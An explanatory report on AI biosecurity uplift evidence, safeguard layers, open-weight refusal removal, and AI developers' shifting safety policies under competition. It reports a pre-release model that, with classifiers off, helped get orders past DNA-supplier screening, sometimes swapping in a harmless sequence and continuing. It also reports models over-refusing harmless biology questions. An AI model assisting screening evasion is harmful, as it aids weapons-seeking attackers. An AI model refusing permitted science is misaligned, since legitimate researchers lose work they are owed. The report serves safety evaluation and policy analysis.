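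For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added some tests that are closer to original research. Turner quotes the descriptions in the system card:

- **Bio-Probe** uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates how likely the experiment is to support it.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to invent new methods for making predictions in biology, and grades both their accuracy and their novelty.
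- **Sequitur Research's exercise** simulates several weeks of laboratory work in a well-equipped facility, and the model has to design the experiments and recover from its own mistakes without human guidance.

These tests are more relevant than a knowledge quiz to how much a model could help experts. But all three are exploratory, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a warning score for Sequitur's exercise. A model's score on that exercise could therefore rise a lot without triggering any particular response from the company.

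OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new biological threats. They used short, open-ended requests, like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might make when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about what a novice could get by asking vague questions, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the model could help an expert develop an existing idea.

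### Misuse in practice

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five biology cases, but the company could not establish what the users intended. The wording of a request rarely reveals intent, and a provider normally sees only the part of a project that passes through its service. It cannot inspect the user's laboratory or find out what the user did after it closed the account. Cases like these show that people ask models for sensitive help, but not how many of those people are dangerous or whether the answers made anyone more capable.

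The lack of attacks is weak evidence too. Transformer points out that nobody has yet carried out a real biological attack with AI's help, but such attacks were extremely rare before AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack had been 1% and models had doubled it to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in three years would fall only from 97% to 94%, so three years without one would be likely in either case.

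### How well experts predict uplift

Before Active Site's results came out, subject experts and superforecasters predicted them in a companion survey. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated both how easily novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

A forecast about a terrorist attack is much harder to get right than one about a trial, because it also requires guesses about who will attempt an attack and whether the police will stop them. It is also difficult to check, because experts who estimate that AI has raised the yearly risk from 0.5% to 1%, for example, could be badly wrong for decades without anyone being able to prove it. A company still needs forecasts, since it has to use some probability when it weighs a release against a delay. But the mistake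 about this trial is a good reason to try a wide range of probabilities instead of relying on the experts' average.

The survey covered mid-2025 models and people with almost no laboratory experience. Experts who overestimated the danger in that case might still underestimate what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### An attack as a chain of steps

An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and failure at any one of them stops the attack. The chance of completing the whole series is:

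P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here *p₁* is the chance of completing the first step, and each later *p* is the chance of completing that step after completing the earlier ones. This example uses invented numbers for four steps, the last of which almost always fails.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The model triples the chance at step 1 | 60% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 3 in 10,000 |
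| It also raises step 4 to 10% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30 in 10,000 |

The model triples the chance of success at one step, which triples the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but more than 99.9% of attempts still fail. Even if the model made the first three steps certain to succeed, 99 out of 100 attempts would still fail at the last step.

A tiny risk can matter when the possible harm is very large. If there were ten attempts a year, and each success killed one million people, raising each attempt's chance of success from 1 to 3 in 10,000 would add an average of 2,000 deaths a year.

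Small improvements can also multiply. If a model made each of four steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be almost four times as likely to succeed. In practice, the gains may not multiply this way. Active Site's pooled estimate for the three core tasks was a factor of only about 1.3, partly because the models gave no clear benefit on the DNA task.

Attackers can retry a step that fails. If a step works 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A model that makes each attempt quicker or cheaper could therefore help an attacker even if it does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed.

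How much a model helps depends a lot on which step of an attack is the attacker's weakest, and nobody is sure which that is. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but failed to release it effectively. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work, and most AI tests concentrate on design and production. The weakest step may therefore be one that few researchers test. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. DNA screening would make such materials harder to get, whatever the models can do.

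### Why the results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk. Their results seem to conflict, since models more than tripled novices' accuracy in the computer-based trial but made no clear difference to the main result of the laboratory trial. The age of the models cannot explain this, because both trials used similar models from 2025.

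The tasks given to participants explain part of this. A model can directly answer a question on a computer, but a laboratory task also requires someone to act on the answer, notice when something has gone wrong and ask the right question about it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer. An expert can discard bad advice and use the rest, so a model that makes many mistakes may help a trained scientist more than a beginner.

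The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of success on the core tasks, and its pooled estimate allows for an effect of up to 2.6 times on a typical task. The models of mid-2025 may well have helped novices a lot with information and somewhat less with laboratory work, which would fit both results.

The planning trials are harder to reconcile. Anthropic found notable uplift in biology, while Amazon found no material uplift. But the companies tested different models on different groups of people, and Amazon counted uplift only if both new and revised plans improved. Because they defined uplift differently, each company could be right about its own model.

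The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help in the laboratory. Today's models probably give more, but that is an inference. Models appear to have improved at biology since then, judging by OpenAI's protein-design results, but no published laboratory trial has measured what a novice can do with a model from late 2026. The 5.2% result doesn't prove that current models are safe, because it comes from older ones. Nor do the knowledge tests prove that anyone could make a weapon, since they don't cover most of the work involved.

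### A trial that could settle the matter

A better trial would repeat Active Site's design with current models and many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core tasks, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Participants should also have more than eight weeks and should carry out the whole process with harmless organisms, because testing tasks separately cannot show how failures accumulate from one step to the next.

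The trial would need four groups. One should have only the internet, and another a current model without safeguards, to show what the model can do. A third should use the public version with safeguards, to show what most attackers would get. A fourth should use the best open-weight model, as a comparison for people who count only the risk a model adds beyond what open-weight models already pose.

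A trial of how much a model helps attackers should also include trained biologists. Researchers usually study novices because there are many of them and experts are expensive to recruit. But an expert may need only a little help to become dangerous, far less than a novice. Several leaders of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had advanced degrees. If a model helps experts first, a trial with only novices could miss the danger until much later.

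The researchers should say beforehand what result would count as significant uplift. For example, developers and governments might agree that a doubling of the completion rate among novices would require the strongest safeguards, and that a result whose whole interval lies below 1.2 would justify lighter ones. Without an agreement, each side could interpret the same numbers as it liked, as happened with the first trial. An independent body should run the trial, because a company waiting to release a model has an interest in the result.

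Even a well-designed trial would take too long to inform the decision to release a particular model. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. The practical solution is to run a large trial every year or so and give the same models the quick computer tests at the same time. Researchers could then learn which test scores predict success in the laboratory, and developers could use those tests to judge models released between trials.

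## Whether safeguards hold, and what they cost legitimate users

A model with a dangerous ability may still be safe to release if safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. The largest developers say they take this approach, matching their protections to the model's dangerous abilities. If safeguards fail, a company can keep the ability from attackers only by withholding the model, which strengthens the case for requiring proof of safety before release or giving a public authority the power to block it. Safeguards that stop attackers may also block legitimate users, because a biologist and an attacker may ask the same question.

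### The layers on a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests | Requests that hide their purpose or differ from the training examples |
| Classifiers | Separate programs read requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Topics they have not learned to recognise, and any traffic that doesn't pass through them |
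| Account monitoring | Automated tools and staff look for suspicious patterns across conversations | Work that a user does elsewhere |
| Vetted exemptions | Approved organisations get fuller answers, so the company can stay strict with everyone else | Approved people with harmful aims, and intruders who use their accounts |

When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that OpenAI applies outside the model, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information. Companies can also link a model's training to safeguards outside it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

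An example with invented numbers shows how refusals and monitoring work together. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's refusals has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying indefinitely will almost certainly succeed. If each failed attempt also carries a 5% chance that the company closes the account, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. With five accounts, that chance rises to about 60%. Monitoring therefore works much better with identity checks that keep banned users from opening new accounts.

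A new model's safeguards can be weaker than its predecessor's. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI then adjusted what both models refuse. The company already retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which shows whether old weaknesses have returned but cannot reveal new ones.

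### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

The weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals shows why testers need to examine each layer of safeguards separately. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the same underlying model: one with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with the full safeguards that the public would get. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

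One of its tests measures whether a model will help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. With classifiers off, earlier pre-release models refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request even without classifiers. The final report followed on 13 November, four days before the release.

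The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user would probably never have noticed the weakness. But SecureBio points out that an attacker might get past the classifiers, or the company might switch them off for a trusted customer. The model's own refusals would then be the next barrier, and testing only the public version would not have shown that they had almost disappeared.

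A short outside assessment can be very useful. In four days, SecureBio found a serious flaw, and it later confirmed that the corrected version passed the same test. It also had virologists question the model by hand, which can reveal problems that a fixed set of prompts misses.

A short assessment is much weaker evidence that no flaws remain. If a model refuses all 300 of a tester's separate requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and a determined attacker would look for different ones. A developer may also fix only the weakness a tester reported and leave a related one in place. SecureBio had a week between receiving the corrected version and delivering its report, while an attacker could spend months on the public model.

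What testers can measure also depends on which versions the developer provides. In April 2026 SecureBio had one week with two early versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological filters off throughout. SecureBio could therefore measure what the model could do, but not how well the complete system would protect the public. The arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra was better, because SecureBio could test each layer separately and then together.

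### BioTIER and changes after launch

SecureBio also tests models after their release. Its BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

- 249 prompts concern the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for nearly everyone.
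- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. Models should answer these only for verified researchers.
- 144 prompts concern harmless biology, including safe questions that come close to dangerous topics. Models should always answer these.

The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. On the first two tiers combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and seven other Claude models also refused more than 90% of the prompts. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused only 41.1%, so a developer's strongest safeguards may not cover all its products.

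Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about one particular dangerous topic, which Marshall and colleagues chose not to name. That topic also accounted for more than 40% of the failures of the four most cautious models.

BioTIER uses single, direct requests and does not try to bypass safeguards. A high score therefore shows that a system recognises dangerous requests when they are made openly, but not that it would resist a skilled attacker. The test also counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong.

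In July, the researchers repeated the test on four leading models that they had first tested in May:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from blocks outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless prompts in this test.

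SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the dangerous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. System cards describe safeguards at or just before launch, so they can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. A developer that relies on refusal rates to justify a release should keep publishing them for as long as the model is available.

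### Safeguards on open weights

Someone who downloads a model can use it without most of these layers, because classifiers and account monitoring normally run on the provider's computers and don't come with the weights. The remaining protections are the model's trained refusals and any filtering the developer did to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

Those refusals offer little protection, since Steph Guerra's team at RAND could remove them cheaply from open models with close to frontier capabilities. Guerra thinks obtaining a highly capable open model and stripping it of refusals is "within reach of many capable actors". Some novices may still be unable to do it, and removing refusals can measurably reduce a model's performance, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

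Many open models refuse few dangerous prompts even before anyone tampers with them. The most cautious open model in the BioTIER study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of them. Marshall and colleagues also estimated how many answers someone could get by taking each prompt to whichever model would answer it. The most permissive of the 52 models answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Four leading closed models together answered about 60% in July, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers.

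SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is a serious problem for any company that relies on its own safeguards, but the conclusion is slightly overstated. A weaker model's answer may be wrong, and a novice might not notice. SecureBio also estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months, so strict safeguards on the newest models still delay attackers' access to the best help.

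Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove through tamper-resistant training, which prepares a model to keep its safeguards when someone retrains it. Researchers usually measure success by how many steps of hostile retraining the safeguards survive. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the methods are improving but the barriers are still "frighteningly low". It adds that the engineering skill needed for retraining is a fragile barrier, because AI agents can increasingly do the work for people who lack that skill. Guerra says it is unclear whether tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be achievable. So far, this training has made attacks harder without changing RAND's basic finding.

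Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data to keep a model from learning it, but they must still show that the knowledge is absent. Scale AI, working with SecureBio and several universities, found that harmful knowledge may remain in open biology models even after developers have filtered the data, and that people can recover it with common techniques. Those models learn from biological sequences rather than ordinary text, so the finding may not apply equally to chatbots.

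Few developers of open models seem to check these things thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, propose tests for models that anyone can modify. Of the 37 families of open models they reviewed from 2025 and early 2026, only one followed all four practices they looked for, and most followed none.

Users can easily remove a model's refusals once its weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish weights should assume that some attackers will use the model without refusals. Open weights have real benefits for research and independence from large companies, but the developer needs to show that the model is safe enough without safeguards, or keep it on its own computers.

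### What refusals cost science

On a hosted model, stricter safeguards usually block more legitimate questions by mistake. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 of every million biology questions come from attackers, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million questions, it would block about 10 from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users.

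Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, was uncommon in the original BioTIER study. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model on dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3%. Its wrongful refusals were concentrated on questions close to dangerous topics, so they would affect a virologist much more than someone studying plants.

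Some later safeguards were even stricter. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic said in the same month that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. At least on direct requests, many of the earlier refusals had evidently inconvenienced honest users without making anyone safer.

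OpenAI's models for biologists show more directly what legitimate users lose to safeguards. On the biological-risk test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, refused 9.4%. So for roughly 20 in every 100 questions on this test, OpenAI offers approved customers an answer that it denies to the public.

These rates don't measure how often biologists are refused in ordinary work, because the test concentrates on risky subjects. The approved version is also more restrictive than the one it replaced, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the questions, according to Infobae. But the approved version is more capable, scoring 61.3% on tasks from working scientists, up from 44.0%.

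Some people hindered by safeguards still accept them. In Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a report on a TIME article, James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the synthetic DNA company Twist Bioscience, says chatbots' refusals to answer some questions about viruses frustrate researchers, but he thinks they are the right decision. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has admitted, Infobae reports, that the restrictions on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

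Refusals can also withhold help from the people who would benefit most from it. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model gave SecureBio's biologists meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although they still had to supply judgement. Experts can use such help to develop a vaccine or to cause harm, so developers have begun to consider who is asking, as well as what they ask, when deciding whether a model should answer.

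### Who gets fuller access

OpenAI has gradually widened access to its Rosalind models. In April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a wider group in June: qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

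OpenAI kept the same eligibility rules for GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae reports that OpenAI verifies the businesses that apply and runs compliance checks on every applicant outside government. Government bodies apply through a separate route, but may use the model only for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Organisations need further approval to connect the model to their own software.

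Two programmes help groups that might not be able to pay. *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes an academic plan that gives selected laboratories up to 30 free accounts for up to a year. Infobae says the plan is for laboratories at American universities. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that non-profits and small teams may also apply to the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Its early partners include SecureDNA, which uses the model to improve DNA screening.

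These rules mostly judge organisations, so they favour scientists at well-organised ones. An independent researcher, or a new company with no compliance staff, may have an excellent reason to use the model but no easy way to prove it. Students can get access only through an approved laboratory. Universities outside the United States can apply for ordinary access but don't qualify for the free academic plan.

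Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. Vetting could therefore be unfair, because a virologist at a public hospital in a poor country may face an outbreak first and still have less access to the model than a drug company in Boston.

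Vetting doesn't remove the need for other safeguards. A degree or an employer shows that someone has skills, not that they have good intentions, and someone might steal an approved user's account. When a company relaxes its classifiers for a trusted customer, it relies more on the model's own refusals, which is another reason the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra mattered. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

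Developers should address unfair exclusion through better vetting rather than open access. Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent, since scientists can already access private records under agreed rules. For AI models, universities, research funders or national health agencies could vouch for individual scientists, so that a small laboratory would not need its own compliance department. Rejected applicants should get a reason and a chance to appeal. Developers could also publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of organisation, so that outsiders can see whom the rules exclude.

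## Whether developers keep their own rules under competition

A company that hosts a model can loosen a classifier, widen an exemption or rewrite a threshold whenever it likes, and it is most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release a better model. The case for leaving release decisions to companies therefore depends on whether they follow their own rules when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Two problems make this hard even for honest, careful leaders.

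### The collective action problem

A company that delays a release to improve its safeguards loses customers and investment, while most of the benefit goes to the public. That benefit may be small if rivals carry on as before. This is a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and the result is worse for everyone.

In an example with invented numbers, five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker can try them all. Strong safeguards cost each company $1 billion a year.

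| Companies with strong safeguards | Yearly chance of a major attack | Total cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 | Nothing |
| One | 10 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Four | 10 in 10,000 | $4 billion |
| All five | 2 in 10,000 | $5 billion |

If four of five companies spend a total of $4 billion on safeguards and the fifth has none, an attacker who tries every model will use the fifth, and the spending makes nobody safer. Real attackers are less thorough, so one company's safeguards do some good. But the BioTIER tests found a similar pattern among real models, with rivals answering many of the dangerous questions that Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

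Anthropic cites competition as the reason for the largest change it has made to its rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

It is reasonable to argue that the world is better off if a careful developer keeps up with its rivals, but any developer that believes it is more careful can use this argument, and outsiders cannot easily check that belief. The argument is stronger against pausing development than against delaying a release, because a company that keeps a finished model in-house for three months loses sales but can still study the model.

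### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for everyone.

Suppose that a certain kind of release really is unsafe, and that each of *n* companies independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

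1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly releasing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten companies it is 65%. The public faces this risk even if no company is greedy or reckless.

The companies probably don't make fully independent errors, because they use similar tests and often the same outside testers. If they all made the same errors, the chance would stay at 10%. The curse matters most for open-weight models, because one wrong release is permanent.

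One remedy is for each company to release a model only if most of the five judge it safe. If three had to agree, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. Rivals are unlikely to give each other such a vote, but a company could get part of the benefit if, before releasing a model, it asked why others had held back a similar one.

When AI developers compete, one company's mistake may lower the standard for the whole industry. Once one company has released an unsafe model, its competitors can say that their own releases add little risk.

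### What Anthropic promised in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's policy is a good case for comparing promises with conduct because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the company would first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

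Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Regular risk reports, and protections that Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do |
| If safeguards are not good enough | Temporary measures, then withdrawal or a pause in training | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
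| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | No specific commitment |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than the basic protections | No such duty |

The promises about competitors cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
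- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their protections, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

The second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and can prove it. If four rivals each had an independent 70% chance of proving it, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%.

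As in the rule on outside review, "highly capable" refers to the ability to automate AI research, so a model that could only help experts design new biological weapons would not trigger either promise to delay. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company added in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that wording leaves the choice to Anthropic.

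The change was less abrupt than the table suggests. A footnote in version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. But the footnote was an exception to a general rule against unsafe releases, and version 3.0 has no such rule.

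The difference is even smaller for help with known weapons, because Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, whatever its competitors do. The old pledge mattered most for future models that need protections the company does not yet have.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in the post announcing the change. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to impose similar rules on everyone. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. As an example, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest of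 its five security levels is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the future requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to change the rules openly before its models reached the levels where those requirements would apply. Changing the rules openly is more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break.

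The reasons do not fully support the change, though. Version 2.2 already covered ambiguous test results by treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and says the protections proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The third reason justifies rewriting the requirements for the most dangerous models, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped its general promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards.

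thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the critics' case in detail. He says that the change broke promises many people had relied on when they made important decisions. His main complaint about the new version is that nothing in it has to happen before a model's release, so the company can "just release things". Anthropic must make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic also decides whether the argument is strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough.

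He also points out that the three situations leave out the most likely one, in which a strong competitor is close behind and has weaker protections. He presumes Anthropic would then go ahead if it thought itself sufficiently better than that competitor. He worries that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, as thezvi reports, thinks it is an advantage that a risk report cannot block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down what they find. This argument has some merit, since people whose report could stop a major product would be under great pressure to soften it. But a report without that power protects the public only if someone else acts on it, and at present that depends mostly on the same company's leaders.

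Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives both sides some evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

The report also shows how a company can comply with its rules by changing them. Under Anthropic's rules in February, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" certain attackers. In May, Anthropic changed the threshold to whether a model could replace scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report says Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

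The revision also tightened the threshold in one respect. The February version covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the May version covers weapons that could do comparable damage. The new wording may also describe the danger better. But outsiders cannot tell whether the models would have crossed the old threshold, and they have to take the company's word that it changed the wording for the right reasons. thezvi now expects any leading company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He thinks companies should sometimes accept the drawbacks of following a rule that seems wrong in a particular case, since that is the purpose of committing in advance.

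### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has a similar escape route. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that this has happened;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
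- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions, especially the last, are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote. If every company followed the last one, none could use another's carelessness to justify lowering its safeguards to the same level. But that condition is relative, so a developer with almost no safeguards could lead OpenAI to settle for weak ones that were still slightly better. This is a practical concern because anyone can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models.

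The second condition relies on marginal risk, so it becomes easier to meet as more dangerous models become available. Several small adjustments could add up to a large increase in risk.

The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of the clause because it gives critics, customers and legislators a chance to object, though OpenAI doesn't have to wait for their objections.

### Eleven months without classifiers

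A company may also fail to follow its rules unintentionally. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's account of the company's risk report, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

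The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking answers and turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers covered by CB-1. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

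The company then had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months.

| Group of transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors hired to attack the safeguards | 378 |
| Other contractors | 62 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

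That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Although none of the 30 sampled was concerning, nearly 10% of the 378 could have been, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker would also have wanted to join this group, since its members had a legitimate reason to ask for dangerous information. And the review depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

The lapse appears to have broken Anthropic's own rules. Version 2.2 of those rules let the company give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards only if some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring and retained logs provided equivalent assurance. The contractors used the models without classifiers or effective monitoring, and often without adequate vetting. Anthropic had published a detailed standard and announced that it was in force, but for eleven months it did not meet that standard for about 50,000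 people.

Nothing in the published account suggests that Anthropic turned the classifiers off to keep up with a rival. Competition may still contribute to such errors, because a company that releases models every few weeks has less time to check that each safeguard is running.

In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low while the gap was still open. The company had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms. It has since raised that rating to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

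Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. It confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have had no such lapses, or may not have looked for them or reported them. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose lapses, companies will disclose fewer of them.

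### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

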